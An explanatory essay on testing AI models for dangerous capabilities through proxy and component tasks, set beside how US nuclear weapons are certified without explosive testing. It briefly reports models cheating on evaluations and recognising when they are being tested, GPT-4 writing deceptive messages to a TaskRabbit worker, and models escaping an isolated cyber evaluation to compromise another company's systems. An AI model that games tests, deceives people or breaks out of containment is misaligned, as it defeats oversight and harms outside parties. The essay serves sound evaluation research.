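# Assessing dangerous AI capabilities without eliciting them in full

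## Why some AI capabilities are tested indirectly

Companies that build large AI models test them, before and after release, for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. Government institutes and independent laboratories run similar tests. None of them can test directly for the gravest harms. To learn whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a tester would have to give the amateur the model and see whether they made one, which nobody can lawfully do. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), anyone who knowingly develops or produces a biological agent "for use as a weapon" faces a fine, imprisonment for up to life, or both. A further clause, which appears in FindLaw's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, exempts protective work, bona fide research and other peaceful purposes. That exemption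 covers a trial in which volunteers grow a harmless microbe, but it is very hard to see how it could cover one in which they build a working weapon.

So evaluators reason from indirect evidence: exam questions, single steps of the task, laboratory exercises with safe materials, attacks on simulated networks.

### The basic terms

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI system that could enable severe harm, either because someone misuses it or because the system acts harmfully on its own. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and "self-proliferation", the ability to escape its developer's control and pay for its own computing power. Skill at finding exploitable flaws in software is one example, though defenders want the same skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for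 Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers a skill dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. By this definition, a model that explains uranium enrichment has not brought an ordinary person close to a bomb, because that person still has no centrifuges or fissile material.

*Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. It can make a large difference. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance.

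In a *full demonstration*, a model carries out the dangerous task itself from start to finish, such as breaking into a real company's network and taking control of it. A *proxy task* is a safer task whose result evaluators take as evidence about the dangerous one, such as breaking into an imitation of that network on isolated machines. A *component test* checks whether a model can do one part of a larger task, such as working out why a laboratory procedure went wrong.

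*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other resources available to them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared people who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people who had only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants with a little relevant schooling and no expertise wrote attack plans, some using the model and others using only public tools. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. They sometimes rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Participants wrote plans but made nothing,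 so the result does not show that they could produce a weapon.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, collects the wording of these thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. OpenAI set its threshold for biological and chemical threats at giving novices meaningful help relative to the tools available in 2021. Gupta and colleagues instead gave their comparison group an ordinary present-day search engine. The choice of baseline matters because the same model could offer a lot over the tools of 2021 but little over what anyone can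 find online now.

### Less effort, or a safer task

Evaluators can stop short of a full demonstration by holding back effort or by changing the task. An evaluator who tries a model for an afternoon with a bare prompt and no tools is holding back effort. Evaluators can also make a strong effort, by giving the model good tools, removing its tendency to refuse and training it further, but change the task by testing it on a simulated network. Nearly all the published evidence on indirect testing concerns changed tasks. This focus makes sense because a low score after a weak effort reflects the tester's effort as much as the model's ability.

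Scores on capability tests can change a lot with the model and tools used. Luca Righetti's 2024 essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, cites a Google test of whether models could find and exploit a certain class of software flaw. The score rose from 2% to 71% when the testers switched to a newer model and gave it better tools. Because both changed at once, the whole increase cannot be attributed to better elicitation. Even so, the 2% quickly became a poor estimate of what AI could do in this area.

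Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses a task scores as badly as one that cannot do it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its survey of practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), that this training masks abilities that even poorly resourced people could reach with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the refusals) or some basic further training. Developers therefore keep "low-refusal" versions for testing only. The Forum suggests that testers match the effort a realistic adversary could manage and add a margin, because outsiders often find better techniques within months of a release.

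Outside testers often lack the access they need to test a model thoroughly. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers who share a single rate-limited connection to a model and hit its usage caps before they can run thorough tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models also increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. More hours of access might not solve those problems.

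Developers and regulators increasingly rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says many of these arguments assume that if a model does not show a capability in evaluations, it probably cannot cause harm with it. Weak elicitation undermines this assumption because the model may be capable of more than it showed, even on the task tested. If evaluators instead use full effort to elicit the capability on a safer task, it is still uncertain whether that task resembles the dangerous one closely enough.

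These tests can understate or overstate the risk. The Forum notes that experts may pick the wrong skill to test, so a model that fails could still help an attacker in some way nobody checked. A well-run laboratory trial can overstate the risk because it gives volunteers a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a criminal would have to find alone.

### Reasons for stopping short

Some AI capabilities are tested indirectly because demonstrating them successfully would itself cause harm. A released pathogen, for example, infects people whatever the motive for releasing it. Even Righetti's "gold standard", the most convincing test he could design, relies on a proxy task. Non-experts would try to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish on their own, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. He suggests that an expert could supervise the work,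 and that a trusted team working with law enforcement could take over the most dangerous steps. Even with these precautions, he allows that the trial might be too impractical or unethical to run.

Many tests that pose no physical danger would still be illegal or unethical. Breaking into a hospital's network without permission, for example, is a crime even if the only purpose is measurement, and it would involve patients who have not agreed to take part. The Frontier Model Forum says that even the most realistic assessments of CBRN weapons and cyberattacks rely on proxies because of legal and safety obstacles. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot and should not perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories, military systems or real crises.

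Then there is the information a test produces. Shevlane and colleagues separate four kinds that could help the wrong people:

- results, which may reveal that some new attack is possible at all
- test questions, on which others could train their own models
- elicitation techniques, which work for attackers as well as evaluators
- models that evaluators have deliberately trained to be dangerous

Test results can themselves be sensitive, as in the remark about the 1940s that the most valuable secret of the nuclear bomb was that it could work. The risk of giving a model extra training in the capabilities of concern is in tension with the case for strong elicitation. The Forum counts such training among good practices, while Shevlane and colleagues compare its more inventive forms to gain-of-function research in virology, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Both positions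 seem right, so the test models need tight security.

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, was testing whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would help with building them. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the testing was so sensitive, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. That was probably the correct decision, but it means the public cannot check the conclusion.

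Cost is another strong reason to test indirectly. Righetti's trial would give each participant $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months. For a hundred participants, the $50,000 payments alone would total $5 million, not counting laboratories, staff or prizes. Smaller trials are affordable but often can't settle the question. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* had too little statistical power to yield significant results. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks uplift studies on biological tasks as the strongest evidence of AI-enabled biological risk, but also includes cheaper tests in its hierarchy. Because new models arrive every few months, most assessments will have to rely on the cheaper tests.

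Finally, a test can do damage by accident. When the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4, it had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues give this as a mild example, and their extreme example is a badly managed test of self-proliferation in which the system actually proliferates. Using a safer task reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had left their isolated environment and compromised another company's systems.

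### From a proposal to company policy

Testing for dangerous capabilities became a recognised field in 2023. Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and institutes, proposed two sets of evaluations, one to test what a model can do and the other to test whether it is inclined to do harm. They recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This rule makes capability tests central, because it lets a developer raise the alarm without first predicting anyone's intentions. The researchers also warned that companies might trust the results too much and release risky models. According to METR, companies began publishing safety policies built around such tests in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised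 to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve had published policies. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and in seven the company said it intended to elicit a model's full capabilities.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually test in stages. They first compare a new model's scores with those of an older model they have already judged safe, which takes days. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for the skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, the steps where would-be attackers tend to get stuck. If the model has all of these skills, developers may run an *end-to-end test*, which covers a whole chain of steps but stops short of a full demonstration by using harmless materials or simulated targets.

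### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Evaluators who test an AI system only on safer tasks have to judge how confidently they can draw conclusions about a dangerous task that nobody has carried out. US nuclear weapons scientists have faced a similar problem since 1992, when the country began a voluntary moratorium on nuclear explosive tests. NNSA's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* describes how the agency assesses and certifies its weapons through modelling, simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Congress established this work, the Stockpile Stewardship Program, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1994, according to a Department of Energy brochure (2017).

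The comparison with AI is mostly informal, and no published work appears to apply the whole stewardship method to AI systems. Existing work borrows from related nuclear fields instead. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines how states check each other's compliance with agreements, and whether similar checks could cover the specialised chips used to train AI. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

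Anthropic has also worked directly with NNSA to assess its models for proliferation risk. Anthropic, NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. The collaboration uses the agency's knowledge of weapons but not its methods for certifying them.

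## How nuclear weapons are certified without explosive tests

The United States carried out its last nuclear explosive test underground in Nevada in September 1992, bringing its official total since 1945 to 1,054. Weapons scientists still rely on the archive of measurements from these tests, including the tests that failed, but have had no way to extend it since.

On a plain reading, U.S. law no longer forbids new tests. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* bars underground testing after 30 September 1996 only until a foreign state conducts a test, and India and Pakistan both did so in 1998. The long pause in U.S. testing has therefore rested mostly on policy, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) still lists testing policy as an issue.

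### What replaced testing

Victor Reis, a former head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took charge of the Energy Department's defence programmes in 1993 and led the development of the Stockpile Stewardship Program. The *Overview* that opens the National Academies' review of the laboratories' methods describes the program's aim as learning to simulate the separate processes inside a nuclear explosion, then using that knowledge to extend the life of existing weapons. Congress also wanted to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, which the statute puts ahead of the goal of a safe and reliable stockpile.

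The programme has mostly maintained old designs. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), the United States had not taken a warhead through the full development process since the late 1980s. Instead, it refurbishes existing warheads, replacing anything from one or two key components to many. The weapons laboratories test and model the altered warhead, a military review group examines their report, and the laboratories then issue a letter that formally recertifies the weapon. Every weapon type in the stockpile is then reassessed each year.

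### The kinds of evidence

The difficulty lies in the warhead's nuclear explosive package, which holds the fission and fusion materials and the chemical explosives that set them off. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), written for JASON, a panel of independent scientists that advises the government, separates this package from the engineering around it, such as the firing circuits and the outer container. Engineers can test the surrounding parts as often as they like, but they can test the package only in pieces or with something essential missing.

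**Inspection.** Technicians take sample weapons out of the stockpile, dismantle them and look for corrosion, cracks and chemical decay. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the order that sets the current safety rules, calls this surveillance and requires it to be routine and periodic. Inspection shows a weapon's condition and whether its parts still meet their specifications, but not whether a given crack would affect how the weapon explodes. Small samples also tend to miss rare defects. If one weapon in a hundred had a flaw, a sample of ten would miss it about nine times out of ten.

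**Tests of non-nuclear components.** Engineers heat, shake and fire the switches, batteries and detonators, and the military flies weapons that carry inert stand-ins for their nuclear materials. This is in some ways the best evidence in the programme, because engineers can repeat a test until they have failure statistics. When NNSA worried that years of refurbishment would make warheads differ from the explosively tested designs, the National Academies noted that the concern applied much less to electronics and control systems, which engineers can test fully. However, component tests leave out the explosive package, which is the part of the weapon that causes the most concern.

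**Experiments with surrogate materials.** Scientists can build a mock-up of the package, replacing the plutonium with a metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction. They set off the chemical explosive and take x-ray pictures of the metal as it collapses inward, recording how it moves and how dense it becomes. The law names one of the machines for this work, the Dual Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test Facility at Los Alamos. The work is called "hydrodynamic" because metal flows like a liquid under enough pressure. But the metal isn't plutonium, which behaves unusually even for a heavy metal, and no chain reaction occurs.

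In subcritical experiments, scientists use plutonium in an amount or arrangement that can't sustain a chain reaction. They shock it with chemical explosives and record the response with instruments. Unlike tests with surrogate materials, these experiments show how plutonium itself behaves under forces similar to those in a weapon. They don't include the nuclear explosion, and scientists must still calculate how results from a scaled-down experiment apply to a full-size weapon.

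Congress asked JASON to review these experiments, and the panel replied in a letter of October 2016. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the panel as finding that for every weapon in the stockpile "margins are adequate and uncertainties are within margins", both for normal operation and for safety in an accident. JASON's case for more subcritical experiments was therefore that ageing and the remanufacture of parts might increase the uncertainties in future, and that scaled experiments with plutonium might reduce them.

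The panel also found that the underground complex in Nevada where scientists carry out subcritical plutonium experiments lacked adequate x-ray equipment. Without x-ray images, scientists cannot learn what they want from these experiments. NNSA has since set out to build a large x-ray machine for the site. The letter shows that a programme can have the right kind of experiment and still lack the instrument needed to learn from it.

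At the National Ignition Facility in Livermore, California, 192 laser beams heat and compress a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel. In December 2022, a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, more than the 2.05 megajoules the lasers had delivered to the target. Scientists use such experiments to measure how matter and radiation behave at temperatures and pressures that otherwise occur only in stars and nuclear explosions. The experiments have no fission stage, and the capsule is far smaller than anything in a weapon and has a different design. A successful shot therefore helps check the physics in the computer models but provides little direct evidence about any particular warhead.

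**Computer simulation.** The National Academies call the simulation codes the "centerpiece" of the approach, since everything else feeds into them. The codes combine models of the physics, data on materials, results from the experiments above and from the old nuclear tests, and much expert judgement. Scientists adjust parameters in the codes until the output matches selected test results.

That adjustment is necessary, but it weakens validation, which means checking a simulation against results from the real thing. The check is much less convincing when scientists have already tuned the code to the same results. A better check is whether the code predicts the result of a test that nobody used in the tuning. Past failures are especially valuable because they give some idea of where a weapon stops working, which a long run of successes does not. Eardley and colleagues urged the laboratories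 to put their records of failed and anomalous underground tests into a searchable database and to train new designers on them. They also wanted the laboratories to determine one important adjustable factor, which they call a "knob", to within about 5%.

A simulation includes only the physics that people have put into it. Scientists can also trust a code most for weapons similar to those they tested, and every refurbishment makes a warhead slightly less similar. The experimental equipment is ageing as well. Many of NNSA's science facilities are decades old, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

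### Comparing margin with uncertainty

In 2001 the laboratories began developing a common method, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), for combining inspection reports, x-ray images and simulations, none of which is enough on its own. GAO reported that by 2006 NNSA had endorsed QMU as its principal method for assessing and certifying the stockpile.

The method starts from the observation that some processes either work or don't. Ordinarily an engineer who wants to know how far an output R might be off takes the error δx in each input, multiplies it by how steeply R responds to that input, and combines the results:

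δR = √[ Σ (∂R/∂xᵢ · δxᵢ)² ]

This works when the output changes smoothly. Eardley and colleagues give the example of a petrol engine, where it doesn't. A spark with enough energy ignites the fuel, and a stronger spark barely changes the energy released. If the spark is slightly too weak, nothing burns. A graph of output against spark energy therefore has a cliff, near which the formula above fails. The important quantity is then the distance between the engine's operating point and the edge of the cliff.

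A nuclear explosion involves a chain of steps, which the laboratories call performance gates. For each gate, scientists estimate the level at which it would fail and the level at which they expect it to operate. The margin, M, is the distance between those two levels, and the uncertainty, U, is how wrong the estimates might be.

The National Academies give an unclassified example. Suppose a detonator needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts. Adding the two errors gives an uncertainty of 15 volts, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) is about 3.3. Simple addition is cautious because it assumes both errors are at their worst together. If the errors are independent, the customary method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives an uncertainty of about 11 volts and a ratio of about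 4.5 for the same hardware. The Academies add that simple addition might not be valid for more complex systems, where the uncertainties may be statistical.

An invented example shows how ageing can lower the ratio of M to U. Suppose a step in a weapon needs 100 units of energy and the design delivers 130, so M is 30, and scientists estimate U at 10. The ratio is 3. Decades later the step delivers 115 units, which halves M to 15. The materials have also changed since they were last tested, so the scientists are less sure of their estimate and raise U to 12. The ratio is now 15/12, or 1.25.

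By the scientists' best estimate, the step still clears its threshold by 15 units, but the largest error they think possible would use up 12 of them. If the ratio of margin to uncertainty were exactly 1, an error that large would put the step right at its threshold. Below 1, the scientists' own estimates no longer exclude failure. They can then increase the margin, say by replacing a part, or reduce the uncertainty, say by running more experiments. Eardley and colleagues warn that these goals can conflict, since a change that increases the margin may also add uncertainty.

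How alarming 1.25 is depends on what U stands for. If U is an absolute limit on the error, any ratio above 1 is safe. If it is one standard deviation of a normal distribution (a bell curve), errors larger than U will happen fairly often. Some distributions have long tails, so very large errors are still rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. The table gives the chance that the step fails in each case, using a Lorentzian curve for the long-tailed one.

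| What U stands for | M/U = 3 | M/U = 1.25 | M/U = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit on the error | 0% | 0% | 0%, with nothing to spare |
| One standard deviation of a normal distribution | 0.1% | 11% | 16% |
| Half-width of a Lorentzian distribution | 10% | 21% | 25% |

So a ratio of 3 can mean near certainty of success or a one-in-ten chance of failure. The definition of M also varies. Eardley and colleagues subtract U before they report the margin, so their ratio is always lower by exactly 1. By their convention, the aged weapon has a ratio of 0.25 instead of 1.25.

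For non-nuclear parts, engineers can find the right distribution by testing many of them. Eardley and colleagues say there aren't enough data to do this for the nuclear components, so scientists estimate the distribution from simulation and expert judgement. The panel thought it was generally possible to tell whether a stated uncertainty corresponded more closely to 65%, 90% or 99% confidence. That is useful, but the chance of being wrong is ten times higher at 90% than at 99%. The panel describes a long tail in everyday terms as the chance that something is simply "broken". Without explosive tests, there are few opportunities to find out how often that happens.

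Deciding which gates to examine also takes judgement, and nobody can calculate M or U for a failure they haven't thought of. In 2005 the JASON panel considered it critical for the laboratories to set up a formal process for identifying every cliff. Gates also affect one another, because a step that only just succeeds may weaken the input to the next step and so reduce its margin. The National Academies therefore want a complete list of failure modes and an account of how they interact, and they caution against treating one overall ratio as the essence of the method. The laboratories calculate margins for many subsystems and then combine them to judge the whole package.

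### What reviewers made of the method

Los Alamos and Livermore had been using the method for about four years when JASON assessed it in 2005. JASON's members, who included the physicists Freeman Dyson and Richard Garwin, called it highly promising but unfinished. They said its "meaning and implications" were unclear, and told the heads of the two laboratories' weapons programmes to write an authoritative definition.

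A larger review followed, the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology for Assessing and Certifying* (2009), because Congress wanted to know whether the method could support a proposed new warhead that nobody would test. Its first finding, given in the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, is that the method is "a sound and valuable framework" for assessing confidence in the stockpile. The reviewers were endorsing a way of organising evidence, and the estimates used in it could still be poor.

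Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear engineering, told the same reviewers that its work had improved its understanding of margins but that much remained to be done on uncertainties. According to the National Academies, one senior manager there said that quantifying uncertainty was at the time a goal and not a reality. This is a little worrying for the parts that engineers can't test, since Sandia works on the ones they can. An earlier GAO review had also raised the possibility of important differences in how the laboratories applied the method. In reply to such complaints, the National Academies said that the role of expert judgement and the patchy test data would cause trouble for any method of assessment, which seems fair.

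### The annual assessment

Officials use this evidence to assess each year whether the weapons work. According to GAO, the President set up this assessment in 1995, and Congress wrote it into law in the defence act for fiscal year 2003. The heads of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, must each assess the weapon types they are responsible for. The commander of US Strategic Command, who would have to use the weapons, must also assess them. Their reports are due by 1 December each year.

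The law requires each of these officials to state whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve a problem. An official who says yes must identify the specific test and explain why nothing else would work. Officials must also list tests that would be useful but not necessary, which makes it harder to leave a doubt out of the report just because resolving it doesn't require a test. The laboratory heads must also state whether their own scientific methods for making the assessment are adequate.

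Each laboratory head must appoint a "red team" of experts, including members from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the assessment. NNSA may also set up a "dual validation team" from the design laboratory that does not have lead responsibility for a given warhead. The team gets all the inspection and underground test data, makes its own calculations and can pursue its own experiments. Having a rival laboratory redo the work is probably the strongest check in the system, because its experts know enough to find mistakes and have no stake in the original answer.

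The Secretaries of Defense and Energy must send the reports to the President by 1 February. They may attach comments but may not change the reports. The President must then forward them to Congress by 15 March. The U.S. Code also forbids anyone, including a representative of the President, to act against or constrain a laboratory director for expressing individual views, apparently because Congress expected that a director might someday have to report bad news.

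However, the reviewers inside this process all come from the same small community, and the law requires the submissions to be classified, so outsiders can't check a margin or dispute an uncertainty estimate. They depend on the unclassified parts of reviews by JASON, the National Academies and GAO. These reviews appear irregularly, usually at the request of Congress or NNSA.

### One-point safety

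Most of the evidence above concerns whether a weapon will work. The laboratories must also certify that it won't go off by accident, and in particular that it is *one-point safe*. This means that if a fire, a crash or a bullet sets off the warhead's chemical explosive at a single point, the blast might scatter plutonium, but there should be almost no nuclear explosion.

The Department of Energy's current order, approved in August 2026, requires that if the explosive starts to detonate at one point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The weapon must meet this requirement "inherently", without relying on any safety device. The yield threshold is above zero because officials needed some line between a nuclear detonation and a trivial release of energy. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* uses the same four pounds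 to define a nuclear detonation for safety purposes.

The figure is conditional. It gives the chance of a nuclear yield once the explosive has started to detonate at one point, and does not include the chance of that detonation starting. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that by the late 1960s different agencies were calculating safety in incompatible ways. Some assumed that an accident had occurred, while others included the chance of the accident, and it was often unclear whether a number applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, resolved this with criteria that remain essentially in force. Besides requiring one-point safety, they limit the chance of premature detonation before a weapon receives its arming signals to one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions,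 and one in a million per accident.

One-point safety is a claim that something will not happen, like an AI developer's claim that its model cannot help someone build a weapon. Past experience is weak evidence for such claims. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia, notes that no American weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear detonation, despite more than thirty accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960 alone. The military took comfort from this record. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs failed or operated as if someone meant to use the bomb. A single switch prevented the explosion, so Goldsboro counts as another success in the statistics.

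When a bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966, the chemical explosive in two of its bombs detonated on impact, but there was no nuclear explosion. These two detonations were close to real trials of accident safety, but showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, by trials alone, takes about three million trials without a failure. Even if all 1,054 American nuclear tests had been one-point safety tests, and every one had passed, they would have shown only that the rate was below about one in 350.

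Around 1968, according to Weaver, Sandia's engineers concluded that they could not get a number for electrical safety from accident records or tests, because there had been too few accidents to calculate from and there were too many possible kinds to test. They instead studied how components behave when they burn or break, and found that several of their basic assumptions were false. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers collected the damaged parts in a "burned board room" and showed visiting officials around it.

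They then changed the design so that they no longer had to predict every accident. They put the critical parts behind barriers that block stray electricity, with switches that respond only to a signal no accident is likely to imitate. Other parts fail early under heat or shock, so that the weapon stops working before its protections fail. Weaver says these passive features let engineers claim safety at levels like one in a million with no underground tests and only limited non-nuclear ones. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the engineers having understood how the parts can fail, and the burned board room shows that they did not always understand this.

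Those features keep electricity away from the detonators, but have no effect once the explosive has gone off. One-point safety depends on the nuclear package itself, so the evidence for it has to come from simulation, non-nuclear and subcritical experiments, and the archive, which includes tests designed to check accident safety. The reasoning about margins still applies, but in reverse, because the expected yield must be far enough below four pounds of TNT to allow for the uncertainty.

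In addition to using probabilities, the Department of Energy has an order that calls for at least two independent measures against every credible sequence of events that could end in an accidental nuclear detonation, so that the second still works if the first fails. The order covers work that the department's own staff and contractors do on nuclear explosives. If the second measure is missing, only a senior official can approve the work, and only if other means make it adequately safe. The department also acknowledges in the order that the word "prevent" implies "an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed".

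## The dispute over confidence in untested weapons

The annual assessment works only if people accept inference in place of a test, and some designers of American weapons never did. Their argument reached the Senate in October 1999, during the debate over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had signed in 1996. The treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, so ratifying it would have turned a voluntary pause in testing into a lasting commitment.

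### The sceptics' case in 1999

Six former secretaries of defence, including James Schlesinger, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, wrote to the Senate majority leader that under the treaty "confidence in the reliability of our nuclear weapons stockpile would inevitably decline". Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona read from their letter on 8 October, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1999).

Kyl's best evidence was historical. President George H. W. Bush had told Congress in January 1993 that about a third of the weapon designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems that arose after deployment. According to a 1987 report from the Livermore laboratory, which Kyl also quoted, scientists discovered three-quarters of those problems only because they were still testing. Together, these figures mean that about one design in four had a fault that only testing revealed.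 The Livermore scientists concluded that "there is no such thing as a 'thoroughly tested' nuclear weapon".

Robert Barker, a former Livermore weapon designer who had advised three secretaries of defence, had testified the day before. He recalled having to tell the secretary "too many times" that a weapon type was unsafe or would not work, when nobody had suspected a problem a day earlier. He said these were "not minor problems" but "catastrophic failures" (Barker 1999).

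He borrowed a comparison from John Nuckolls, a former director of Livermore. A car can be a "lemon", one bad example of a sound model, or it can be subject to a "recall" because every car of that model has the same fatal flaw. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads of one type. If each has an independent 5% chance of failing, about 50 will fail, and military planners can allow for that. The sceptics were worried about a flaw shared by every warhead. If there is a 5% chance of such a flaw, the expected number of failures is still 50, but the actual number will be either none or 1,000.

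They expected such flaws to come from ageing and repairs. Kyl said that designers had expected the weapons to last about 20 years, and that in the past new designs had replaced old ones before age became a problem. Engineers can rebuild worn parts, but materials, factories and staff have changed. Nuckolls warned that rebuilding "may copy existing defects and introduce additional defects". Barker cited the rocket motor for the Navy's Polaris missile. When production restarted after a break, the manufacturers could not reproduce the motor from its specifications, and the Navy had to call people out of retirement to explain how they had made it. The Navy could at least test the new motors by firing them.

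Simulation did not reassure him either. Computer calculations, he said, are "only as good as the data and models you give them", and designers learn the limits of a calculation when a real test contradicts it. In the late 1980s Congress had ordered a programme to develop substitutes for testing and check them against real explosions, at about ten tests a year for ten years. That would have been a full validation, with around a hundred chances to find the substitutes wrong, but the programme ended when testing did, in 1992. This seems to me the hardest of his points to answer, because the United States stopped testing before anyone had finished checking the substitutes.

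The last part of the case was about people. C. Paul Robinson, then director of Sandia, told the senators that much of the loss of confidence would take the form of "a shrinking base of experienced personnel". Robinson (1999) is hard to place on either side. He supported stockpile stewardship, thought it might work, and saw no grave difficulty for Sandia's own non-nuclear parts. But he could not guarantee that it would succeed, or even that anyone could prove it had succeeded. The laboratory directors often called stewardship the best way to maintain weapons without testing, but Robinson admitted that this was "in some sense a tautology", since the government had told them to consider only ways that excluded testing.

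One of the sceptics' examples was weak. The former secretaries compared untested warheads to the Navy's torpedoes early in the Second World War, which often ran too deep or failed to explode because the Navy had barely tested them. Their letter's main illustration was the Battle of Midway, where 47 torpedo aircraft damaged no Japanese ships, but Japanese fighters had shot down most of those aircraft.

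On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Many of the senators who voted against it still wanted the testing moratorium to continue, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). They declined to promise that the country would never test, but it did not resume testing.

### The defenders' case

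Energy Secretary Bill Richardson defended stewardship at the same hearing as Barker and Robinson. According to International Information Programs (1999), a State Department information office, he said the programme was already maintaining the deterrent without underground tests, drawing on more than 50 years of laboratory experience. That was mostly a forecast in 1999, but defenders can now cite the programme's record.

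Some of the doubts raised in 1999 have since been resolved. The plan needed a 100,000-fold increase in computing power, which Barker thought very demanding. The programme's leading machine did about a trillion calculations a second in 1996, and its successor at Livermore passed a quintillion in 2024, a million times as many. Kyl doubted that the National Ignition Facility would ever ignite its fuel, but it did in 2022, years behind schedule.

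Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist whom members of Congress asked to review the historical record in 1987, disagreed with his colleagues there about what it implied, although they had access to the same classified files. He argued that most of the troubled designs had entered service without adequate testing. If so, their history is a poor guide to the later, better-tested designs that make up today's stockpile. Kidder thought the existing weapons were robust enough that engineers could rebuild them without explosive tests.

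JASON concluded in 2006 that most plutonium pits, the cores of the weapons, would last at least 100 years. Schlesinger had told senators of a laboratory estimate of 35 years. In 2009 JASON reviewed the refurbishment programme and found no evidence that the accumulated changes had made the deployed warheads riskier to certify. This finding addresses the fear that small alterations add up, but it covers only the changes made by then.

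In a 2012 report on the treaty's technical issues, a National Academies committee judged that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable for the foreseeable future without explosive tests, provided the government supplied the money and commitment. The technical means for doing so had turned out better than the Academies had expected in 2002. Acton (2025), in *Trump Has an Out on Nuclear Testing. He Should Take It*, quotes the committee's finding that tests too small to detect were unlikely to give Russia new strategic capabilities beyond its existing test experience.

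Defenders often add that no problem since 1992 has required a test. Ernest Moniz, a physicist and former energy secretary, writes in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump's Remarks* that the officials responsible for the annual assessment have certified every year since 1996 that there is no need to resume testing. This record is some evidence that the weapons work, because inspectors look for defects every year and the officials are free to ask for a test. But it cannot rule out a flaw that only an explosion would reveal, which is the kind the sceptics fear most. One would expect thirty years without finding such a flaw whether there were none or nobody had the means to find it.

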